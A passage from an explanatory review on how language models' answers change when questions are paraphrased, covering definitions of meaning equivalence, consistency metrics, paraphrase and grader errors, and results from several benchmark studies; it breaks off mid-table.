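# Surface Form and Underlying Meaning in Language Model Reasoning: Sensitivity to Paraphrase and Training for Consistency

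## What does it mean for two questions to say the same thing?

A large language model is a computer program that continues a given text, one word or piece of a word at a time. When the text is a question, the continuation is the answer. People seldom phrase a question the same way twice, so a dependable model has to give the same answer however the question is worded. Models often don't, and can solve a problem but then get it wrong after someone swaps two sentences or changes a verb. Researchers study this failure under several names, including prompt sensitivity and reasoning consistency, and they all need a way to tell when two questions have the same meaning.

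### One problem, five versions

| Version | Text | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A train ticket costs £12. A bus ticket costs £5 less than a train ticket. Priya buys two train tickets and one bus ticket. How much does she pay? | £31 |
| Paraphrased | The train is £12 a ticket, and a bus ticket is £5 cheaper. If Priya gets two tickets for the train and one for the bus, what is her total bill? | £31 |
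| Reordered | Priya buys two train tickets and one bus ticket. A bus ticket costs £5 less than a train ticket. A train ticket costs £12. How much does she pay? | £31 |
| Irrelevant sentence added | A train ticket costs £12. The train takes 40 minutes. A bus ticket costs £5 less than a train ticket. Priya buys two train tickets and one bus ticket. How much does she pay? | £31 |
| Numbers changed | A train ticket costs £15. A bus ticket costs £4 less than a train ticket. Priya buys two train tickets and one bus ticket. How much does she pay? | £41 |

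Four of these have the answer £31, reached by the same steps: the bus ticket costs 12 − 5 = 7, and 12 + 12 + 7 = 31. The version with changed numbers has the answer £41, even though its wording is much closer to the original than the paraphrase's is, so similar wording is a poor guide to whether two questions mean the same thing.

Two questions can also have the same answer without saying the same thing. If the train ticket costs £13 and the bus ticket £8 less, Priya again pays £31, but only by coincidence. A *meaning-preserving change* therefore keeps both the right answer and the reasons for it the same. A *paraphrase* is a meaning-preserving change made by rewording. Reordering the facts and adding an irrelevant one also preserve meaning in this sense. *Your Language Model May Think Too Rigidly* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2025) sorts such changes into the same three kinds.

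The *surface form* of a question is its particular words, order and notation. Its *underlying meaning* is what it asks and the facts it gives, which together determine the right answer. Yao and colleagues write *f* for the map that takes a question to its underlying meaning, which they draw as a graph of quantities. Two questions *q*₁ and *q*₂ are equivalent exactly when *f*(*q*₁) = *f*(*q*₂). All the questions that share one meaning form an *equivalence class*. The £31 versions in the table belong to one class, and the £41 version and its paraphrases belong to another.

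*Invariance* is the property of giving the same answer to every member of a class. An invariant model can still be wrong, as when it answers "£7" to every version of Priya's problem. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on multiple-choice mathematics problems in their original wording and in seven variants that preserved the meaning. On an easy problem about splitting 64 in a ratio, the model picked the correct option every time. On a hard problem about a complex number, it chose option E for two variants and option A for three, and gave no usable answer for the other two. Another easy problem was to find (*x*+2)² given √(*x*+2) = 2. The model got the original wording wrong and all seven variants right, so comparing only the variants with one another would have shown perfect agreement.

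### Where sameness is open to dispute

The test is easy to apply in arithmetic but not in ordinary language. *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (2024) notes that the field still has no universally accepted definition of a paraphrase. *What Is a Paraphrase?* (Bhagat and Hovy, 2013) contrasts the strict logical definition, identical meaning, with the approximate sameness that most linguists accept, and lists 25 operations that produce approximate paraphrases. Many are harmless, such as replacing "Google bought YouTube" with "Google acquired YouTube". Others would change the meaning of a test question. The list allows "about 25" soldiers to replace "at least 23", and pairs "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" with "Google bought YouTube". Strictly speaking, approximate sameness also doesn't yield equivalence classes, because a series of small, acceptable changes can add up to a large change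 in meaning.

Tone is a milder case. Bhagat and Hovy count "their buses seat 40 students each" and "their buses cram in 40 students each" as paraphrases, while granting that the speaker's attitude differs. That difference doesn't matter to someone asking how many students fit on a bus, but "cram in" is evidence for someone asking whether the school looks after its students. So whether a change in wording preserves meaning depends partly on what the asker wants to know.

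Presupposition, meaning what a sentence takes for granted, causes a similar problem. "Sam stopped smoking" and "Sam didn't stop smoking" both take it for granted that Sam once smoked, as Potts points out in a Stanford course handout. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a word that introduces such an assumption a "presupposition trigger". "Has Sam stopped smoking?" and "Is Sam a non-smoker?" have the same answer if Sam used to smoke. If he never did, the answer to the second is yes, but the first has no straight answer. Emphasis can have a similar effect without changing any words. "Did *Priya* buy the ticket?" suggests that somebody else may have bought it, while "Did Priya buy the *ticket*?" suggests that she may have bought something else.

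Psychologists have argued longest over framing. People rate ground beef more favourably when it is labelled "75% lean" than when it is labelled "25% fat". The traditional view is that this is a mistake, because the labels are logically equivalent. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out the rival explanation that "75% lean" suggests beef is usually less lean than this, "25% fat" suggests it is usually less fatty, and listeners sensibly use the hint. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, introduced the term *information equivalent* for two descriptions when the speaker's choice between them gives a listener nothing to infer that bears on the decision. On their account, deciding differently is a mistake only if the descriptions are information equivalent. Philosophers have taken up the case too. Fisher (2020), in *Meaning and framing*, uses it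 to examine where the meaning of a sentence ends and the hearer's inference begins.

If Sher and McKenzie are right, a model that responds differently to two logically equivalent descriptions is not always at fault, and perfect invariance is not always the goal. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that humans agree with themselves across paraphrases of a set of value questions only about 85% of the time. Of the nine models compared, eight always agreed with themselves and one, Scout, did so about 90% of the time. The models were standing in for human survey respondents, so their greater consistency counted as a defect.

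Most experiments avoid disputed cases by using questions with one checkable answer, and then screen the rewordings. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge whether each rewording asked for exactly the same information, and used a separate program to check that each version followed logically from the other. When human annotators reviewed about 1,250 of the pairs that passed, agreement that the two questions ask the same thing ranged from 92% to 98%, depending on the dataset. The few pairs that differ in meaning are probably overrepresented among apparent failures, because a question whose meaning has changed should get a different answer.

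### How a model arrives at an answer

A model's *prompt* is the text it receives, which includes the question and any instructions or examples. The model uses the prompt to compute a probability for every *token* (a word or word fragment) that could come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. *Sampling* means picking each token at random according to these probabilities.

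*Temperature* is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before a token is drawn. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 69% and 31%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 55% and 45%. As *T* approaches zero, the probability of the more likely token approaches 100%, so "temperature 0" in practice means taking the top token at every step, which researchers call greedy or deterministic decoding.

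A *chain of thought* is the working a model writes out before its final answer, such as "the bus ticket costs 12 − 5 = 7". The model computes each step from the text so far, including its own earlier steps. If it misreads "£5 less" as "£5" early on, the later steps build on that mistake.

A model first learns by predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. Developers then train it further, mostly in three ways:

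- *Supervised fine-tuning* uses pairs of prompts and model answers, and adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, to make those answers more probable.
- *Preference training* uses comparisons. A person or another model picks the better of two responses, and training shifts the model towards the kind that wins.
- *Reinforcement learning from checkable answers* needs no written solutions. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks whether each one ends in £31, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

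In their usual form, all three deal with one prompt at a time and do not directly compare how the model handles two wordings of the same question.

### Wording or chance?

A *flip* is a change from a right answer to a wrong one, or the reverse, when only the surface form has changed. Random sampling can produce the same pattern even when wording has no effect. Suppose a model gets Priya's problem right 80% of the time in every wording. If an experimenter asks the original and the paraphrase once each, one answer will be right and the other wrong in 32% of trials (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), and the experimenter would wrongly report a large effect of wording.

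One way around this is to use deterministic decoding, as Faghih and colleagues and Yao and colleagues did in their experiments, which removes the random draw from the comparison. But greedy decoding exaggerates near-ties. If the model gives the correct token a 51% probability and another token 49%, a small effect of the wording can flip the answer, and the flip looks the same as one from a model that was 95% sure. The alternative is to sample many answers to each wording and compare the rates, which shows how much the wording matters but requires many more runs.

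Some tests deliberately combine variation between runs with variation between prompts. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 easy prompts in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a family counted only if the model was right across repeated runs and variants. The stricter score is a sensible measure of reliability for someone deciding whether to deploy a model. It cannot show how much of the fall comes from wording, because chance also affects the score and close variants may not mean the same thing.

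### Early tests, and where "symmetry" comes from

In SQuAD, a standard test of machine reading in 2019, a system answers a question about a Wikipedia paragraph by marking a stretch of its text. Gan and Ng (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, used a neural network to reword SQuAD questions and kept a rewording only if two human annotators agreed that it had the same meaning as the original. The instructions explained this as meaning that both questions would be expected to yield the same answer. This left 1,062 questions. BERT, the strongest of the three systems they tested, answered 83.6% of the original questions exactly right and 79.9% of the paraphrases. One system correctly answered "flattened" when asked what "was happening to" subscriber numbers, but answered "growth" when the question said "was going on with" instead.

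Gan and Ng also wrote 56 misleading questions by hand, using words from near a wrong answer in the paragraph. When "In what year did Doctor Who begin being shown in HDTV?" became "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?", the predicted answer changed from 2009 to 1963, the year next to "been televised" in the text. BERT's accuracy fell from 82.1% to 57.1%. That is a loss of only 14 answers because the set is small, but it fits their diagnosis that the systems were largely matching strings of words. Around the same time, Shah, Chen and colleagues collected three human rephrasings for each of 40,000 questions about images in *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, and found that the leading systems were also sensitive to rewording.

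*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a general method, borrowed from software testing. In its *invariance test*, the tester makes a change that should not affect the output and checks that it doesn't. The test works on unlabelled text because it doesn't require the right answer. For example, replacing one place name with another in a tweet about an airline should not change whether a program classes the tweet as positive or negative, but commercial programs from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed this test in 7.0%, 20.8% and 14.8% of cases, respectively.

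Ribeiro and colleagues paired this with a *directional expectation test*, in which the output should change in a known way. The version of Priya's problem with new numbers would be an example. The second test is needed because a program that never changes its answer passes every invariance test. They also tested two research models on deciding whether two questions ask the same thing. Both failed about 78% of the time on pairs like "Is Mark Wright a photographer?" and "Is Mark Wright an accredited photographer?", where one added word makes a different question. All these systems were small and narrow by present standards, and their scores are out of date, but researchers still use the test designs.

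The word *symmetry* came from geometry by way of image recognition. Turn an equilateral triangle by 120 degrees and it looks the same, so that turn is a symmetry of the triangle. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, built image networks around rotations and reflections. Ordinary image networks already coped with a picture shifted sideways, since they apply the same filter at every position, and Cohen and Welling extended the sharing to turned and mirrored copies of each filter. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, did the equivalent for order. Their network transforms each item separately, adds up the results and processes only the total:

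*f*(*X*) = *ρ*( Σ *φ*(*x*) ), summing over every *x* in *X*

A sum is the same in any order, so the network's output cannot depend on the order of the items. The network's design guarantees this invariance before any training.

A little earlier, in 2014, Kiddon and Domingos had treated sentences the same way in *Symmetry-Based Semantic Parsing*. They defined a symmetry of a sentence as a change to its form that preserves its meaning. The set of sentences reachable by such changes is its *orbit*, which is an equivalence class. If "William" can become "Bill", "wore" can become "donned" and "sunglasses" can become "shades", then "William wore sunglasses" has an orbit of eight sentences, and allowing the passive voice adds eight more. The paper, which is theoretical and reports no experiments, proposes using the orbit itself to represent the meaning, without logical notation, and learning the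 symmetries from pairs of sentences known to have the same meaning.

The guarantee that Zaheer and colleagues obtained for sets is hard to obtain for language. Adding up the words of a sentence would erase the difference between "Priya pays Tom" and "Tom pays Priya", so a network has to distinguish reorderings that change the meaning from those that don't. Yao and colleagues, who applied the term to large language models, also judged it hard to change a trained model's architecture without harming its performance, so they left the architecture unchanged and put the symmetry into the training examples.

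## How is sensitivity to wording measured, and how much of it is measurement error?

Training a model to be less sensitive to wording requires a way to measure that sensitivity. Researchers use at least eight measures, which can give very different impressions of the same model. Suppose a test has five questions, each in its original wording and four paraphrases, and a model answers every wording once.

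| Question | Original | Para. 1 | Para. 2 | Para. 3 | Para. 4 | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right | right | 1.0 |
| 2 | right | right | right | wrong | right | 0.8 |
| 3 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | 0.4 |
| 4 | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | 0.6 |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0.0 |

Let *c*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the model answers question *i* correctly in wording *j*, and 0 otherwise. Wording 0 is the original. Let *p*ᵢ be the average of *c*ᵢⱼ over all wordings of question *i* (the last column), and let *N* be the number of questions.

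| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original wording | Σ *c*ᵢ₀ / *N* | 3/5 = 60% |
| Average accuracy over wordings | Σ *p*ᵢ / *N* | 2.8/5 = 56% |
| Strict accuracy | share of questions with *p*ᵢ = 1 | 1/5 = 20% |
| Any-wording accuracy | share of questions with *p*ᵢ > 0 | 4/5 = 80% |
| Mismatch rate | share of questions whose original answer differs from the majority answer over all wordings | 2/5 = 40% |
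| Conditional inconsistency rate | among questions with *c*ᵢ₀ = 1, the share with *p*ᵢ < 1 | 2/3 = 67% |
| Invariance gap of a question | √(*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)) | 0, 0.40, 0.49, 0.49, 0 (mean 0.28) |
| Variance of variations | average over questions of the variance of the solve rate between wordings | 0.64/5 = 0.128 |

The model's accuracy is 60% on the original wordings and also 60% when its majority answer over all five wordings is scored. The accuracies match only because two differences cancel out: the majority answer is wrong on question 3 and right on question 4, while the original answer is right on question 3 and wrong on question 4. Faghih and colleagues defined the mismatch rate to detect such cases.

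The invariance gap is the standard deviation of a question's scores across its wordings, where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. It is largest, at 0.5, when the model gets exactly half the wordings right. It is zero for question 1, which the model always gets right, and for question 5, which it always gets wrong.

The variance of variations comes from Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Paraphrase and Solve*, who asked each wording several times and recorded its *solve rate*, the share of attempts that ended in the right answer. With one attempt per wording, the solve rate can only be 0 or 1, and the measure reduces to the average of the squared invariance gaps. With many attempts it can separate wording from chance. Say the five wordings of a question have solve rates *s* of 90%, 90%, 50%, 90% and 80%, which average 80%. The total variance of the individual answers then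 splits into two parts:

*p*(1 − *p*) = Var(*s*) + average of *s*(1 − *s*)

0.160 = 0.024 + 0.136

Wording accounts for 0.024 of the 0.160 total, and chance accounts for the other 0.136, or 85%. A test with only one answer per wording cannot separate the two.

Zhou and colleagues paraphrased grade-school maths problems and had GPT-3.5 answer each wording 40 times. About 12% of the paraphrases raised the solve rate by more than 25 points and 13% lowered it by more than 25. With 40 samples, the standard error of each solve rate is at most 8 points, so chance can explain few changes that large.

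Their figures for the variance of variations are weaker evidence. Expressed as standard deviations, they ranged from 9.7 to 21.3 points for three models of that time on four problem sets. But the main experiments divided 40 samples among up to eight paraphrases, leaving as few as five for each. If the same answers went into these figures, the chance error in a single solve rate could be as large as 22 points, enough to account for much of the variation.

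### How strict accuracy magnifies small differences

If a model gets each wording right with probability *a*, and its failures are independent, it gets all *k* wordings right with probability *a*ᵏ. With seven wordings, a model that is 96% accurate has a strict accuracy of about 75%, and one that is 93% accurate has about 60%. A three-point difference in accuracy becomes a fifteen-point difference in strict accuracy, even though neither model is especially sensitive to wording.

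Any-wording accuracy can instead overstate what a model knows, because it counts lucky guesses. A program that answers true-or-false questions at random will get at least one of seven wordings right 99% of the time. Faghih and colleagues treat any-wording accuracy as an approximate upper limit on what a model knows. This is reasonable for their open-ended questions, where lucky guesses are rare, but would be badly wrong for true-or-false questions. Both measures also depend on the number of wordings, so strict scores from a test with four wordings per question are not comparable with those from a test with eight.

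In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) tried to measure how much of the difference between models comes from this kind of arithmetic. They chose 103 theorems from the library of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, so every original statement is known to be true. GPT-4o then reworded each theorem in up to eight ways, for a total of 760 items. Nine models judged each item TRUE or FALSE. Most of the detailed results come from a first edition with 50 of the theorems and 366 items.

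| Kind of rewording | What changes | Average failure rate, four models |
|---|---|---|
| Connective | "if and only if" becomes "exactly when" | 22.2% |
| Definition | "prime" becomes "has exactly two positive divisors" | 8.7% |
| Order of comparison | √*x* ≥ 0 becomes 0 ≤ √*x* | 8.3% |
| Register | the same fact in other mathematical language | 7.3% |
| Synonyms and syntax | ordinary rewording | 5.3% |
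| Active and passive | "*n* divides 0" becomes "0 is divisible by *n*" | 5.2% |
| Quantifier | a different phrase for "every" or "any" | 4.0% |
| Notation | *n* mod *n* becomes *n* % *n* | 4.0% |

Accuracy over all items ranged from 86.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 96.4% for DeepSeek V3. Their strict accuracies were 50% and 82%, a gap of 32 points compared with 10 for overall accuracy. To estimate the gap expected by chance, Thomas and Thomas shuffled each model's right and wrong marks among all the items and recalculated strict accuracy, repeating this 10,000 times. Shuffling preserves a model's accuracy but removes any link between the wordings of one theorem. The expected gap was 40.3 points, more than the 32 observed. The difference in strict accuracy therefore comes mostly from errors on individual items compounding.

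The real strict scores averaged about nine points higher than the shuffled ones, and the difference was statistically significant for six of the eight models in this analysis. A model that fails one wording of a theorem tends to fail others too, which leaves more theorems with no failures. This would be expected if some theorems are harder than others, and it provides little evidence about the effect of wording.

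### Theorems that every model knows

Thomas and Thomas address this problem with the conditional inconsistency rate, which counts only questions that the model got right in the original wording. When strict accuracy and this rate are computed from the same wordings, strict accuracy equals original accuracy multiplied by one minus the rate (in the five-question example, 60% × 1/3 = 20%). The rate therefore removes differences in how many questions a model can answer in the original wording.

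For the fairest comparison, Thomas and Thomas used the 43 theorems that every model got right in the original wording. At least one rewording led DeepSeek V3 to a wrong answer on 2 of these theorems (4.7%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 18 (41.9%). On the 84 theorems in the 103-theorem edition that every model got right in the original wording, the rates were 9.5% and 41.7%. The larger edition is only a partial replication because it contains the original 50 theorems, although Thomas and Thomas call it independent.

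They also argue that the rate is immune to compounding, but this is only partly right, because the rate still counts a theorem as a failure if the model gets *any* of about six rewordings wrong. If errors were independent across rewordings, a model that gets 98% of them right would have a rate of 11%, and one that gets 90% right would have a rate of 47%. An eight-point difference per wording would become a 36-point difference in the rate. Haiku is less stable than DeepSeek V3 on identical questions, but the size of the gap depends a good deal on this way of counting failures.

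A flip could also happen by chance if the model was close to undecided. To check this, Thomas and Thomas sampled eight answers to each item at temperature 0.7, and called a flip systematic if the model got the reworded theorem right in at most a quarter of its attempts. For Haiku, 35.4% of known theorems had a systematic flip and 37.5% had a flip of any kind. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 10.6% and 12.8%, so chance explains only about two percentage points for each model. DeepSeek V3 had the lowest rate, 4.0%, and the other models fell between 8% and 18%, too close together to rank with 50 theorems. Two of the nine models were reasoning models without a usable temperature setting, so they had only one answer per item.

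Because all 50 theorems are true, a model that always answered TRUE would get a perfect score. Thomas and Thomas therefore wrote a false version of each theorem, for example by dropping a condition or widening the range of numbers it covers, and tested two models on them. Rewording led Haiku to reject 39.6% of known true theorems and to accept 14.6% of the false statements it had correctly rejected before. For Sonnet, the rates were 12.8% and 6.7%. Both models were more likely to reject a reworded true theorem than to accept a reworded false one, and a habit of answering TRUE cannot produce that pattern.

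The ranking of models also depends on the kind of rewording. GPT-4o never failed when the order of a comparison changed, while Sonnet failed 16.7% of the time and ranked seventh of nine. When a definition replaced a term, Sonnet ranked third with a 6.0% failure rate and GPT-4o seventh with 10.0%. No model was best on all eight kinds, so the choice of rewordings partly determines which model ranks first. The individual reversals are uncertain, though, because even the larger edition has only 24 comparison items. Sonnet's failure rate on those was 8.3%, or two items.

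One of Sonnet's comparison failures also shows how hard it is to write unambiguous test questions. Sonnet answered TRUE to the statement that the square root of any real number is nonnegative, but FALSE to the statement that 0 is less than or equal to the square root of *x* for any real *x*. These answers contradict each other. But the theorem holds only because Lean defines the square root of a negative number as zero. In ordinary mathematics a negative number has no real square root, so a careful student might well have answered FALSE to both.

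### When the paraphrase is wrong

Changing connectives looked like by far the hardest kind of rewording, but much of that apparent difficulty came from errors in GPT-4o's rewordings. For example, one theorem states that if *a* divides both *m* and *n*, it also divides *m* + *n*. GPT-4o's version stated that a number divides a sum "exactly when it divides each" part, which is false because 2 divides 1 + 1 but does not divide 1. The answer key still listed the statement as true, so models that correctly replied FALSE were marked wrong.

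Two human annotators examined 15 of the connective paraphrases and found 7 of them wrong. Without those seven, the failure rate for connectives fell from 22.2% to about 11%. Thomas and Thomas propose an automatic audit for such errors, which flags a paraphrase if at least six of nine models answer the original correctly but the paraphrase incorrectly. The audit caught all seven, and one run costs less than $10.

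They then applied the audit to MathCheck, a published benchmark that includes reworded grade-school maths problems. They tested four models and flagged a paraphrase if at least three of them failed it. This flagged four of the 129 problems, and removing those four changed the models' ranking.

| Model | Strict accuracy, all 129 problems | After removing four |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 95.3% (1st) | 98.4% (1st) |
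| GPT-4o | 94.6% (2nd) | 95.2% (4th) |
| Claude Haiku | 93.8% (3rd) | 96.8% (2nd) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.0% (4th) | 96.0% (3rd) |

Thomas and Thomas treat this as strong evidence for the audit, and it shows how fragile a ranking can be. But the three models that changed places are only one or two problems apart. GPT-4o had also answered three of the four flagged problems correctly while the other models failed them, so removing problems that most models fail was almost certain to eliminate its lead.

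The audit has a more basic weakness: it uses the models' failures to decide which failures count. In one of the four flagged problems, the paraphrase changed "0.5 hours" to "30 minutes", and all four models answered 2,100 when the answer key gave 35. Thomas and Thomas classed this as a bad paraphrase, but the models could equally have all failed to convert minutes into hours, which is the kind of mistake a test of rewording should catch.

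An audit can also miss bad paraphrases. Thomas and Thomas inspected 40 MathCheck problems by hand and found four faulty ones, none of which the audit had flagged. In one, Alex's weight in the original problem is 2 less than 4 times Grace's, which comes to 498. The paraphrase is garbled, and a standard reading of it gives 998. The models still answered 498, so their answers didn't reveal the error.

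A faulty comparison can also make a paraphrase look helpful. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, Jenna "has 4 roommates" and the question is what each roommate pays per year towards a $100 monthly bill. The expected answer is $240, with five people sharing the bill, but GPT-3.5 usually answered $300, with four people sharing it, and its solve rate was 15%. When the problem was paraphrased to say that Jenna "shares an apartment with 4 other people" and that "they" split the bill, the solve rate rose to 95%. The new wording makes it clearer that Jenna pays a share too, which probably explains at least part of the improvement.

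### When the grader is wrong

Even with perfect paraphrases, researchers still need a way to decide whether each answer is right. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of the prompt, such as colons, spacing, capital letters and option labels. They found accuracy differences of up to 76 percentage points for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model released that year, and this figure is often quoted.

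The 76 points are an extreme. Sclar and colleagues tested 53 tasks with ten layouts each and measured the *spread*, which is the accuracy of the best layout minus that of the worst. The median spread was 7.5 points. Testing more layouts can only widen the spread, and they estimated that going from ten layouts to twenty would add at least five points for about 17% of tasks.

The scoring method also affected the spread. For their main results, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the allowed answers and took the highest. When they instead checked whether the model's written reply began with the expected answer, the median spread rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model, partly because some layouts led a model to write something that was not a valid option. In one of their examples, a stereotype classification task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer"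 raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6% when they compared probabilities, but lowered it from 61.2% to 33.2% when they checked the written reply.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that grading by fixed rules creates most of the apparent sensitivity. They tested seven models on six sets of questions, using twelve prompt templates for each set. They graded the replies by fixed rules and also with another language model, which was given the correct answer and judged whether the reply matched it in meaning. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of the small model Gemma-2 under fixed rules ranged from 25% to 90% between templates. The standard deviation was 28 points under fixed rules and half a point with the judge. The ranking of the four open models also became much steadier with the judge, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30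 to 0.92.

On competition maths problems, Hua and colleagues used rules that could recognise equivalent expressions, and the resulting rankings were as steady as those from a language model judge. A language model is therefore not essential for scoring answers, and rankings become less steady when the rules are too rigid to recognise equivalent answers.

Hua and colleagues conclude that models are largely robust, which goes further than their evidence. Human annotators checked the answers to 50 questions from each set and found that correctness was the same in all twelve templates for 73% of questions. More than a quarter of the questions therefore had at least one flip that no grading rule can explain, though Hua and colleagues read the result as stability. Nearly half of the graduate-level science questions had such a flip. Flips in opposite directions cancel in the average, as Faghih and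 colleagues also found with paraphrased questions. Hua and colleagues changed only the instructions and layout around each question. They also did not rerun LLaMA-2, so nobody knows how much of the 76 points was due to grading.

An experiment in *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) clearly shows both a grading error and a real fault. It restates the numbers in 3,600 short problems in exactly equivalent forms, such as 3/4 for 0.75, 8.23 × 10³ for 8,230, or 200 centimetres for 2 metres. Five open-weight systems had to end each reply with a number and a unit, and a parsing program read that final line.

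When questions used scientific notation, accuracy fell to between 0.5% and 34.7%. The models had replied in the same style, with answers like "1.494 x 10^4 liters", but the parser accepted only the form "1.494e4", a restriction the instructions never mentioned. After Atta-Duncan converted such answers to the accepted form and reran the parser, accuracy was between 88.6% and 99.6%. Many of the remaining failures were unfinished responses, a separate category from wrong or unreadable answers, from two versions of Qwen3.5-9B that reached the length limit.

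The repaired scores still fell short of invariance. The systems got 96.9% to 99.6% of the problems right in their original form, but only 84.8% to 98.1% right in every form. The share of problems for which a system gave the same answer in every form was almost identical, at 85.1% to 98.1%, because the systems were hardly ever consistently wrong. (Voting over the different forms did no better than voting over paraphrases.)

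The largest remaining fault was in Mistral Small 4, whose accuracy fell from 98.0% to 69.9% when the problem gave its measurements in a smaller unit. Asked for the total length in metres of 11 boards of 330 centimetres each, it worked out 3,630 centimetres and answered "3630 meters". Of its 301 errors with converted units, 265 were wrong by exactly a factor of 10, 100 or 1,000. These errors were the model's, since the parser read the answers correctly. They were concentrated in two of the four kinds of problem that used converted units, where accuracy was 44.3% and 61.0%, compared with 93.5% and 98.0% for the other two.

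Using a language model instead of rigid rules to grade answers introduces other errors. Hua and colleagues got nearly identical results from two different judges for six of their seven models. For the seventh, Gemini 2.0 Flash, accuracy varied between templates by 0.5 points under a GPT judge and by 2.0 points when Gemini graded its own answers. Both judges had a short correct answer to compare with, which makes grading easy.

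Judging safety is harder. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judge models decide whether 141 replies to hazardous prompts were safe, and then divided the uncertainty in the overall score among its sources. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements between judges about particular replies for another 16.7%. The wording of the grading instructions contributed less than 0.5% by itself, though 12.4% came from judges reacting differently to it. In simplified form, the variance of a score is

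Var(score) ≈ σ²(questions)/*N* + σ²(prompts)/*V* + σ²(judges)/*M* + …

where *N*, *V* and *M* are the numbers of questions, prompt versions and judges. Testing more questions shrinks only the terms divided by *N*. A benchmark with thousands of questions and a single judge can therefore report a very narrow margin of error around a score that another judge would change. In Messing's safety test and in a second test on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

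### What a sound measurement needs

Wording can have little effect on a model's average score but a large effect on its answers to individual questions, so an experimenter first has to decide which of the two needs to be reliable. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Messing found that the prompt accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in the overall score, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four versions. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) attributed up to half of the variance in a model's performance to changes that preserve meaning.

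The two results are compatible. Messing measured how uncertain the average is, and answers that flip in opposite directions hardly change it. Romanou and colleagues split the variance of individual right and wrong answers into a share within questions and a share between them. In the five-question example, 0.128 of a total variance of 0.246 lies within questions, which is 52%, even though accuracy on the original wording (60%) is close to average accuracy (56%). Messing also varied only the instructions around each question, while Romanou and colleagues included typos and stray characters, which hurt Claude Opus 4.5 more than paraphrasing did. Its worst-case losses were 6.5 points for typos and spacing errors and 0.4 for paraphrases.

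Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so some of the variance within questions is chance, and they acknowledge that their figure is an upper bound. Removing the chance variance requires running every wording several times, including the original. If a model changes its answer as often between two runs of the original as between the original and a paraphrase, the paraphrase had no effect. Setting the temperature to zero does not replace repeated runs, because it hides near-ties between answers. Messing also cites work in which accuracy varied between runs even at temperature zero, with standard deviations of up to nine points, because of differences in computing infrastructure.

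Repeated runs take a lot of compute and are nearly wasted if the goal is only an average score. Messing found that when two-thirds of the budget went to repeats, the error in an MMLU score was 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as when it went to more questions and then to more prompt versions. This may be why published tests of flips so often have only one run per wording, a design better suited to leaderboards.

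People should check the paraphrases and grades by hand, at least on a sample, and preferably without knowing which model gave which answer. They should look most closely at problems where many models fail, but also check some where every model succeeds, since the MathCheck errors were in problems of that kind. The report should list unreadable, unfinished and wrong answers separately, because a better parser can fix only the unreadable ones. It should also state how many wordings each question had, since strict and any-wording accuracy can't be interpreted without that number.

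The number of questions limits how precisely accuracy can be estimated. For a strict accuracy of around 75%, Thomas and Thomas calculate a margin of error of plus or minus 12 points with 50 questions, 8 with 100 and 6 with 200. Testing models on the same questions and wordings somewhat reduces the uncertainty in the differences between them, because a hard question then counts against all of them. Even so, a few dozen theorems can separate Claude Haiku 4.5 from DeepSeek V3 but can't rank most of the models that score between them.

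## How often do models change their answer when a question is paraphrased?

Paraphrasing a benchmark's questions usually changes a model's average score by only a few points, but it changes a much larger share of the individual answers. Faghih and colleagues measured both effects in 13 models, from the small Qwen3-0.6B to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on four benchmarks: SimpleQA (obscure facts), TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions), GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) and MATH-500 (harder competition problems).

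GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, following instructions either to change the structure, for example by reordering clauses, or to use a particular tone, such as formal or casual. Faghih and colleagues discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, then ran their two automatic checks of meaning. On GSM8K, this left about eight paraphrases per problem. The models answered with greedy decoding. Maths answers were graded right or wrong, while answers to factual questions could also be graded "not attempted", for example if the answer was "I don't know".

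### Steady averages, unsteady answers

Across the 13 models, average accuracy over all wordings was mostly within five points of accuracy on the original wording, and the largest difference was 7.3 points. But the original wording got a different label from most wordings on up to 23.3% of questions, and the paraphrases got conflicting labels on up to 47.6%. The table shows the strongest model overall and the smallest.

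| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, original wording → average | Original label differs from majority | Right answer gained or lost | Paraphrases conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
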